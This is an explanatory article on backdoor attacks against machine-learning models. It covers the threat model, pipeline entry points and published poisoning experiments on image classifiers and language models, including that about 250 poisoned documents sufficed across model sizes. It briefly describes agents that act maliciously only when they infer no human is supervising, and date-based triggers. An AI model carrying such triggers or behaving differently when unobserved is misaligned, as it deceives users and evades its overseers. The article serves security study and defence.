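# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning systems through compromised production pipelines

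## What a backdoor attack is and where an attacker can enter

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on almost every input but gives an output the attacker chose when a secret signal, the trigger, appears. In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a classifier of American traffic signs on data they had tampered with, then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, yet classified signs without a note about as well as a model trained on untampered data. A self-driving car that relied on this classifier might fail to stop at the junction.

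The hidden behaviour is the backdoor (many researchers call it a trojan), the note is the trigger, and the wrong label is the target behaviour. Triggers and targets vary between systems. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveys cases such as language models completing a sentence offensively after a trigger phrase and coding models suggesting insecure code. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers backdoors that make a model waste energy or computing time, so the target need not be a wrong answer.

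Attackers can plant a backdoor because a model learns its behaviour from examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples with known answers through the network, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. The rule for recognising a stop sign comes from this process rather than from a programmer, and it is spread across the weights, where people can't easily read it. An attacker can slip in poisoned examples, such as pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". The network then has another pattern to learn, and it learns this one easily because a bright square is simpler to pick up than the features that distinguish real signs.

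Training is expensive, so few developers do all of it themselves. A large model first goes through pretraining, the biggest stage, usually on text or images from the public web. It is then fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, to suit a task or a style of behaviour. For a chatbot, that dataset may include sample answers written by people and their judgements of which of two answers is better. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often carry out data collection, training and deployment. At each handover in this production pipeline, someone has to trust work they did not do.

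### The threat model

Gu and colleagues describe two parties. A user wants a model, fixes its architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and sends this to a trainer along with training data. The trainer sends back weights. Let H(x) be the output that an honestly trained model would give on an input x, and G(x) the output of the tampered model. The attacker picks a secret property P, with P(x) = 1 if x carries the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not, and a function l(x) that gives the desired output. The attack then has to meet two conditions:

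- Wherever P(x) = 1, G(x) = l(x), and l(x) differs from H(x).
- On the user's validation set, the accuracy of G is at least a*.

The user holds back a validation set that the trainer never sees. The threshold a* may come from the user's experience, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract. The user accepts any model that reaches a*, without checking anything else.

An ideal tampered model would also match the honest one exactly wherever P(x) = 0, but Gu and colleagues do not require this. Their attacker may change some answers on clean inputs as long as overall accuracy stays above a*. This looser condition is the realistic one for a buyer who has no honest copy to compare with.

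The attacker may interfere with training in any way, including adding poisoned examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings, or setting weights by hand, but may not change the architecture, because the user specified it. An attacker who could change the architecture could easily create a backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and a switch that overrides the first network's answer. Under this restriction, the attacker must instead find weights that make a single ordinary network both perform its normal task and respond to the trigger. Training on poisoned data is one way to find them.

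In a variant, the user downloads a finished model from an online repository instead of hiring a trainer, then fine-tunes it for a new task. For the attack to work, the tampered model must be accurate on the new task and still misbehave on triggered inputs after the user has altered some of the weights.

Nearly every backdoor experiment reports clean accuracy and attack success rate, which both follow from the definition. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs with P(x) = 0. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with P(x) = 1 on which the target behaviour appears. An attack needs both to be high. For a text generator, l(x) is better treated as a set of acceptable outputs, such as any program with a certain flaw, and someone has to decide whether each output belongs to that set.

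The success rate should exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the attacker's target. It also needs a clean model for comparison, because a sticker can cause errors even without a backdoor. In one of the traffic-sign tests, the yellow square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Only errors beyond that baseline should be attributed to the backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing fails

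Suppose that a fraction q of natural inputs happens to carry the trigger, and that the user tests the model on n inputs drawn at random. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, and all n miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a million and n is 10,000, this chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the user would need about three million tests, each with a trustworthy answer to check the output against.

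Even a tester who meets the trigger may learn nothing from it. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets about 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs wrong anyway, and random sampling shifts that count by about 30 in either direction, so one more misread sign doesn't stand out. A tampered model that does as well as the untampered model on clean inputs but gets every triggered input wrong loses at most q in expected accuracy, which here is one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

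The attacker also chooses q. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all the untampered images, then used bright pixels there as the trigger. That makes q zero, so the formula gives zero for every n. A more common trigger is riskier for the attacker. If q were one in a thousand, the trigger would appear in about ten of 10,000 tests, and a person who looked through the individual errors might notice what they had in common.

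### Attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to cause an error in a model that nobody has tampered with. NIST cites an attack in which researchers made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the signs. The researchers had to search for a pattern that exploited an existing weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any sticker and create a weakness that it triggers. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are designed to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

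Planted backdoors are harder to distinguish from accidental flaws when only the finished model is available. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing document of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural trojans", flaws that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass, for example, may learn to treat grass as a sign of cows. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. The two cases differ in whether somebody put the flaw there, which the model's weights do not record.

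Untargeted poisoning enters by the same route as many backdoors but aims to make the model worse overall. In an early case, attackers filled spam messages with words from legitimate email, so that the retrained spam filter began to block legitimate email as well. NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose this kind of attack, but they do not expose a backdoor. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's pronunciation of one digit in a speech recogniser. The formal definition of a backdoor could cover this if P were true of very few inputs. By convention, though, a backdoor has a trigger that the attacker can apply to many different inputs.

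Prompt injection attacks a language model without changing it. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process at run time, such as a web page or an email, and relies on the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Removing the text ends the attack. Some attacks fall between prompt injection and backdoors. Reese and colleagues count as backdoors a method that poisons the worked examples in a prompt and another that poisons the document store consulted by an agent (a language model that acts through tools). Both have triggers, but what the attacker plants is outside the model, so replacing the model's weights with clean ones would not remove it.

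Malware in a model file is a separate threat from a backdoor in the model's weights. Some file formats can run a program when a user opens the file, and criminals have uploaded files that exploit this. The harm comes from conventional code and doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so conventional scanners can look for that code. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers that look like the other weights, so those scanners have no code to look for.

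### Points of entry

NIST classifies attackers by what they control and what they know. An attacker may control training examples, labels, the model's weights, source code or run-time inputs, or may only be able to send queries. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. The same terms apply to inspectors. An inspector with black-box access can only query the finished model, while one with white-box access can also read its weights. The table shows what an attacker controls and knows at each stage of the pipeline.

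| Stage | Who could reach it | What they could change | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who publishes where developers gather data; buyers of expired web domains that host part of a dataset | A small share of the training examples | Which sources the developer is likely to use; nothing about the model |
| Labelling | Annotators, contractors, users who rate answers | Labels and preference judgements | The labelling task; nothing about the model |
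| Outsourced training | The training company, its staff, intruders on its cloud platform | Data, settings and weights, within the user's architecture | The accuracy the user expects, but not the validation examples |
| Training code | Maintainers of software libraries, authors of code that ships with a model, insiders | The learning procedure, its random numbers, sometimes the architecture | How the victim's training run uses the code; often nothing about the data |
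| Stored weights | Insiders, intruders on storage or cloud systems | Any weight | The weights and architecture, but not the original training data |
| Model hub | Anyone with an account, including imitators of a trusted publisher; intruders on the platform | The whole model and the code that comes with it | What downloaders look for and how they test |
| Fine-tuning | Suppliers of small datasets, annotators, firms that fine-tune for others | Part of a much smaller dataset; for a firm, the weights as well | The task and data format; a copy of the base model helps |
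| Compiler and runtime | Authors of the software that translates and runs the model; anyone who gets a tampered package into it | The computation, with the stored weights intact | How the model depends on that software |
| Hardware | Chip designers and makers; people with physical access or a program on the same machine | Stored bits or arithmetic | The chip's design or memory layout, and usually the weights |

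Very roughly, the stages that the most people can reach give an attacker the least control. An outsider can easily add poisoned examples to public data, but cannot see the rest of the dataset or try the trigger on the model before release. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who publishes repositories of poisoned code, offers changes to popular projects, posts snippets on developer forums and inflates the popularity counts that make a repository look worth copying. Model hubs are an exception, since a stranger with an account controls every weight of the model they upload, though the difficulty there is getting anyone to download it.

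Outside attackers often can't control how training data is labeled. For example, someone who submits a file to a malware-scanning service can choose its contents, but antivirus software decides the label. Clean-label attacks work within this limit by using poisoned examples whose labels look correct, so the examples also pass a human check. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more poisoned examples. The limit largely disappears in language-model pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text, so whoever writes a page supplies both the input and the target output.

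An attacker needs less knowledge than one might expect. Goldblum and colleagues describe the basic poisoning attack as model-agnostic, meaning that the same poisoned dataset plants the backdoor in different models, so the attacker need not know which one the victim will train. Editing weights directly requires more, because the attacker must have the model, though not its training data. In one method that Goldblum and colleagues review, the attacker generates artificial examples from the model, adds a trigger designed to activate particular neurons, and retrains only a few layers.

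An attacker can plant a backdoor through tampered code alone, without poisoned data or weights altered in advance. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the program files that accompany a model. When victims fine-tune the model on private data on their own computers, this code picks out secrets such as passwords and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. Code can also build a backdoor into the model's architecture. Reese and colleagues mention malicious versions of standard components, such as the functions that each layer applies to its results.

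In the last two rows of the table, the weights can be unmodified. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) attacks image generators through the software that supplies their random numbers. The weights remain bit-for-bit identical to the official release, so checking the file will not reveal the attack. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for a particular chip, can introduce exploitable inconsistencies. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work on dormant hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits in the chip that stay idle until needed. An attacker can also flip bits in a running machine, though *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that this requires physical access or a foothold on the same machine. For all of these attacks, G(x) has to mean what the whole system computes, including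 its software and chip, because the weights only partly determine the result.

### Who supplies the trigger

Some backdoor attacks require control of only the training data. Reese and colleagues describe semantic triggers, which are ordinary features of a scene, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. The attacker mislabels training pictures that already contain the feature and never has to alter an input. Anyone who later photographs a red car sets off the backdoor without knowing it, as does a user who types a trigger phrase for their own reasons. NIST's taxonomy describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at run time. That description fits the Post-it note, which somebody has to stick on the sign, but it is too strict as a general rule.

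This is convenient, but the attacker loses control of the timing, and q goes up. If one street scene in a hundred contained a red car, a test set of 10,000 would include about a hundred such scenes, and the backdoor could lower measured accuracy by up to one percentage point. The model might still pass the threshold, but a careful tester would have much more to find.

Sometimes the trigger is in the model's circumstances rather than in the input. Reese and colleagues discuss models that change their behaviour when the prompt indicates a certain year, and an agent that acts maliciously only after inferring that no human is supervising it, for instance because it was launched with user confirmation switched off. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the hardware the model runs on. Chips differ slightly in their arithmetic, and an attacker can prepare a model so that these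 differences make its output wrong on one kind of chip and leave it correct on another. The same input x then gives two different answers, so the secret property has to be P(x, e) rather than P(x), where e stands for the circumstances.

This undermines the testing calculation more than a small q does. The formula requires tests to sample the conditions the model will meet in use, but a laboratory usually holds e fixed. If the trigger is next year's date, every test this year will miss it, however large n is. Next year, every input may carry it. A tester could change the date supplied to the model, but would first have to suspect that the date mattered.

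## Experiments that poison the training data of classifiers

Researchers first learned how backdoors behave by poisoning the training data of image classifiers. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks that are small and old by today's standards, but the results still explain how a network learns to respond to a trigger. Researchers have since tried the same attacks on current models, with mixed results.

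### How a classifier learns the trigger

The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, gives the copies the target label, and puts them in the training set beside the originals. The victim then trains as usual. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as a sum of two parts:

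Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, t)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss, which measures how far an output is from its label. The first part covers the clean images xᵢ with their labels yᵢ, and the second covers the stamped images x′ⱼ with the target label t. The training program lowers both parts without distinguishing between them.

Early in training, the loss on the poisoned images is large. The network still classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a stop sign, but the image is labeled "speed limit". Changing the response to red octagons would make the network misclassify the clean copy of the same picture, along with every other clean stop sign. The yellow square is the only difference between the two copies, and often the only feature that the poisoned images share. Corrections from different poisoned images therefore tend to cancel out on other features and add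 up on the square.

A toy model makes this more exact. Suppose the network's score for the target label is s(x) + c·τ(x), where τ(x) is 1 if the stamp is present and 0 if it is not, and c is a weight that starts at zero. With the usual loss for classifiers (cross-entropy), each training step on a poisoned image raises c by

η(1 − p),

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the network currently gives to the target label. So c grows quickly while the network gets poisoned images wrong, and slows down as p approaches 1. Once c exceeds the lead that the true class normally has, the stamp decides the answer. On a clean image τ is 0, so c has no effect on the answer and the training step leaves c alone. This is why clean accuracy barely moves. A real network also has to build the detector τ out of its own layers, which may disturb its other work a little.

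### BadNets on digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their untampered network classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They ran all 90 single-pixel attacks meant to make the network read one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. The network failed to give triggered digits the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

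They also tried a harder target behaviour, in which the network had to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so it had to recognise a 3 before it could call it a 4. One ordinary network learned both the correct labels and the shifted ones, and chose between them according to whether the trigger was present. It failed to give the shifted label on 0.56% of triggered images, while its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the untampered network.

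An outsider could not have carried out all of these attacks. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the step size or the number of images per training step to get training to converge. A dishonest training company can do that, but an outsider who can only add images to the dataset can't. Gu and colleagues also report that the attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set, but even that is a lot of data for an outsider to supply.

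The traffic-sign test used 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about as large as a Post-it note would be on the sign.

| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered network) | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
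| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The attack worked with all three triggers, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 4 to 12 points. A buyer who checked only overall accuracy would accept at least two of these networks, but might reject them after comparing their accuracy on each class with that of an honestly trained network.

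The network misread a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it, in a test that used one photograph of one sign. This shows that a trigger learned from digitally edited pictures can also work as a paper note photographed by a camera, but not how often it does.

Gu and colleagues then looked inside the networks. In the digit classifiers, some filters in the first layer (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) were dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign classifiers, probably because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer (the last one that uses filters), they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. The three groups correspond to τ in the toy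 model.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

If a network has neurons dedicated to the trigger, the backdoor might survive when a user fine-tunes the network for another task. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retraining it on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch, a common practice at the time. They also surveyed a public model repository and concluded that an attacker could replace a model with a tampered one.

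The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. A network produced by the same steps from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the other's by 2.5, so roughly 11 points can be attributed to the backdoor. The effect was real but modest, since the trigger made the network less reliable but no longer forced a particular answer.

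The 25-point loss that people often quote from this experiment comes from a strengthened version, in which Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor k before the retraining. At k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the honest network. Accuracy on clean signs was also lower, at 68.3% compared with 72.7%, a drop of 4.4 points that Gu and colleagues reported as 3%. At k = 100, accuracy fell to 30.8% on triggered signs, but it also fell to 59.4% on clean ones, and a user would probably have rejected the network.

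The test also favored the attacker, because the user never retrained the layers that contained the trigger neurons. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when further training changes every weight, as it often does with language models.

### An attacker who can only add examples

The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team who can add a few images but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the network named the target person with a probability above 85%, since a door lock or payment app would require similar confidence.

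The least demanding attack used five copies of one photograph of a person, each with slight random noise and labelled as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the network misidentified every new noisy copy of that photograph. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. This is a very narrow backdoor, closer to targeted poisoning, because it works only for one picture and its near-copies.

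A trigger that works on anybody's face took more examples. With 57 images of people wearing digitally added purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also mixed a faint pattern k into the whole image x, using the formula αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets how visible the pattern is. With 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2, where a random pattern is hard to see, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker later used the pattern at the same strength and 97% of the time when the attacker raised α to 0.5. An attacker can therefore hide the trigger from people who inspect the training data and still use a more visible version in the attack.

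Fifty-seven images out of 600,000 is only about 0.01%, but people in the dataset had fewer than 500 images each on average, so the poisoned images would make up around a tenth of a typical target's examples. The choice of trigger also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images, 57 examples were still enough for the purple sunglasses, but the success rate with large black-framed glasses was only 7%. The sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes, which may make them easier to learn.

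### Poisoned images with correct labels

All these attacks except the single-photograph one put visibly wrong labels on images of many different things, and a person who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would notice the error. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images can be found in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. The standard attack needed only 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set. But when they poisoned 100 images and sorted the whole set by how badly a small trusted classifier did on each one, about 20 of the poisoned images were among the worst 300, where a person checking by hand would find them within an hour.

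Stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as birds labelled "bird", keeps every label correct but hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. In the toy model, this happens because the network can recognise a bird without the stamp, so p is already close to 1, the step η(1 − p) is close to zero, and c stops growing before the stamp can outweigh anything else in an image.

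The attacker therefore has to keep p low for as long as the network ignores the stamp. Turner and colleagues did this by making the images harder to classify before stamping them. In their more effective method, they took a separate classifier and searched for a small change to each image that raised the classifier's loss on the correct label as much as possible:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises ℓ(θ, x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

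The limit ε keeps the picture recognisable, so a person still sees a bird, but the features that a network relies on now indicate another class. During training, the network keeps misclassifying such an image unless it uses the stamp, so it learns to associate the stamp with the image's label. With 75 images altered in this way, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half the classes, and test accuracy did not visibly change.

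Turner and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the stamp from the poisoned images and measuring the loss during training. The loss on the unstamped images stayed high throughout, while the loss on the same images with the stamp was low, so the network had never learned to recognise the birds themselves. When they poisoned every image in the target class, the network relied entirely on the stamp and misclassified every clean image of that class.

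They also found that adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger, but heavy noise weakened it. An image with no recognisable content only teaches the network to label an image "bird" when the stamp is its only clear feature. That association is too weak to override a clear picture of a truck in a test image. The best poisoned images have strong features of the wrong class, so the network learns to follow the stamp despite them.

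Goldblum and colleagues describe another clean-label method, which slightly alters images of the target class until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of images that contain the trigger. The poisoned images can then implant the backdoor without displaying the trigger.

Clean-label attacks, which give poisoned examples correct labels, normally need more of these examples and still succeed less often, according to the review of earlier work in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). But *Narcissus* (2022) reports an effective clean-label attack that poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires only representative examples of the target class. The disadvantages seem to depend on how carefully the attacker designs the examples. Correct labels also help poisoned examples evade filters, since mislabelled examples are often the easiest kind to catch, according to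 the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

### Triggers in front of a camera

A digital trigger reaches the network exactly as the attacker drew it, but the appearance of a physical trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, varies with the camera's angle and distance and with the light. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of similar changes on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a three-by-three-pixel square in one corner of the image as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Making the square darker also weakened the attack, though making it brighter did not. Flipping the image left to right cut the success rate to about 1%.

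Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, found a similar weakness with real objects. They photographed a person with a black square, six centimetres wide, stuck on the forehead. The face-recognition network misidentified the wearer as the target person in 91% of photographs under easy conditions, but in 5% under difficult conditions, with changes such as angle, distance and lighting. A triangle and a pair of glasses did about as badly.

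The attacker can recover much of this loss by varying the trigger during training. Xue and colleagues randomly scaled, turned and tilted the poisoned images, changed their brightness and added noise, which raised the success rate under difficult conditions from 5% to 78%. Li and colleagues used much the same method to restore their attack's success rate to 100% against flips and small shifts. Both attacks altered the images afresh as training went on, which requires control of the training run. An attacker who can only supply data could presumably add many varied copies instead, but this would take more poisoned examples. The victim's own training methods may also strengthen the attack. Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images to improve accuracy, and Turner and colleagues found that this ruined a trigger in one corner but strengthened one repeated in all four.

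Wenger and colleagues reported results more favourable to the attacker. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. When photographs containing the trigger object made up a quarter of the training data, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on the VGG16 network, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Results on two other networks were less consistent. White tape succeeded only 81% of the time on one of them, and several triggers lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

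Earrings were the least effective trigger, at 69% success on VGG16, because of their position. The network relies mainly on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, success fell to 81%. An attacker therefore has to use an object that sits on the area the network relies on. Blurring, compression and noise in the test photographs reduced success much less, at least for larger objects.

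Xue and colleagues criticise this experiment because the volunteers faced the camera at a convenient distance, wearing the objects as they had in the training photographs. These conditions probably account for most of the difference between the two results. A physical trigger works well under conditions like those in the poisoned images and becomes unreliable outside them.

Later studies of object detectors, which find and label several things in a scene, fit this reading. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), a T-shirt bought online made its wearer disappear from the detector's output, with a success rate of up to 100% in most conditions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), which also used a T-shirt, reports better results at short range and narrow angles. *FIGhost* (2025) describes a trigger drawn on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which a drone activates with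 an ultraviolet lamp. The attack fails at long distances because the sign is too small in the image, but short range is enough because a car has to get close to read the sign anyway.

### What still holds for current models

The claim that ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor has held up best. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reran the basic attack on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. The attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. Some of the classifiers were not neural networks, so the weakness comes from learning from examples in general. However, the datasets are as old and simple as those in the original experiments.

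The trigger neurons have a counterpart in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, recorded a model's internal activations for many images with and without the trigger, and averaged the differences to get a direction r in the space of activations. A direction is more natural to look for than a single neuron because a transformer need not give each feature its own neuron. When they added r to the activations of clean images, the model's prediction changed to the target label for 93.7% of the images.

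They then removed the direction from the weights. After scaling r to length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations with W − rrᵀW, which can't write anything along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. These averages cover 33 models in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time. The result is stronger evidence than the activation maps in *BadNets*, because it shows that the direction causes the behaviour. Finding r requires knowing the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it couldn't do the same.

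Researchers agree less about how much of the training data an attacker must poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a method that trains models to match images with their captions. It reports almost perfect attacks with 0.01% of the training pairs poisoned, compared with the 1% to 10% that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need. But Karayalçin and colleagues found that attacks poisoning 1% of the data succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time on some of their transformers. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. A *BadNets*-style trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time with 10% of the training data poisoned, and never with 0.1%. The shares reported in 2017, whether tiny or large, are therefore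 not a safe guide to current models.

Clean-label and physical attacks have also been extended to newer systems. *CBV* (2026) applies a clean-label attack to vision-language models, and the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset. *CIS-BA* (2025) replaces the visual pattern with a trigger based on how objects interact in space. It reports nearly 100% success on two object detectors in video, with a drop of only about 5% at extreme angles and longer distances. Earlier triggers had stopped working at around ten metres. Angle and distance now seem less of a fixed limit on physical backdoors than they did in 2021.

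### What small, closed datasets cannot show

Most of these experiments used a fixed collection of images, to which the researchers added poison that was certain to reach the training run. The percentages are therefore hard to apply to a real pipeline. Wenger and colleagues needed to poison 15% to 25% of their data, compared with 0.5% for Xue and colleagues and 0.01% for Chen and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from the size of the datasets. Wenger and colleagues had only about 430 clean photographs, so they needed roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones, while the other two teams used 50 and 57. None of the three experiments can show how many poisoned images an attacker would need in a dataset of billions that a developer has filtered and cleared of duplicates.

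The physical tests are even smaller. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends, using real sunglasses as the trigger. Two of them fooled the network every time after 40 poisoned examples, but the other three did not do so consistently even after 200. Xue and colleagues took 20 photographs per setting. If all 20 succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the photographs are independent, but pictures of the same person in the same session are not.

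Tests on a closed dataset also miss accidental triggering. In the main experiment by Wenger and colleagues, the clean photographs showed the volunteers without any of the seven trigger objects, so accuracy on those photographs does not measure how the classifier would treat an innocent stranger wearing sunglasses. Triggers can also arise on the open web without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found the same unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images, and in a popular open-source model.

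## Experiments that poison the training data of language models and agents

Language models train on far more data than the early image classifiers did, even in some experiments, which use hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words). A larger corpus is harder to poison if a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to write more, but it gives no protection if the backdoor requires only a fixed number of documents.

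The toy model of a classifier suggests that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, however many clean examples there are, because clean examples don't change the weight on the trigger. But a real network uses the same weights for many tasks, so clean training could gradually remove the backdoor. Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed, without testing this, that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%.

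### 250 documents at every size

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, so the smallest models saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data. For each of the eight resulting combinations of model size and corpus size, they ran tests with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number.

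The target behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which for a passage of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 equally likely tokens. They compared the text that each model generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

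With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, and their share of the largest corpus was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, about 22 times their share of the largest model's training data. If success depended on this share, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the largest corpus would need about 155,000.

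The experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the number needed for a successful attack may still grow somewhat with model size. It could be near 100 for the smallest model and near 250 for the largest. Even then, it would have risen by a factor of at most 2.5 while the training data grew more than twentyfold.

Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy of its weights saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many were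 packed into the same training step, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate steps towards the behaviour. This favours an attacker who poisons web pages, since those pages would normally be scattered through the corpus.

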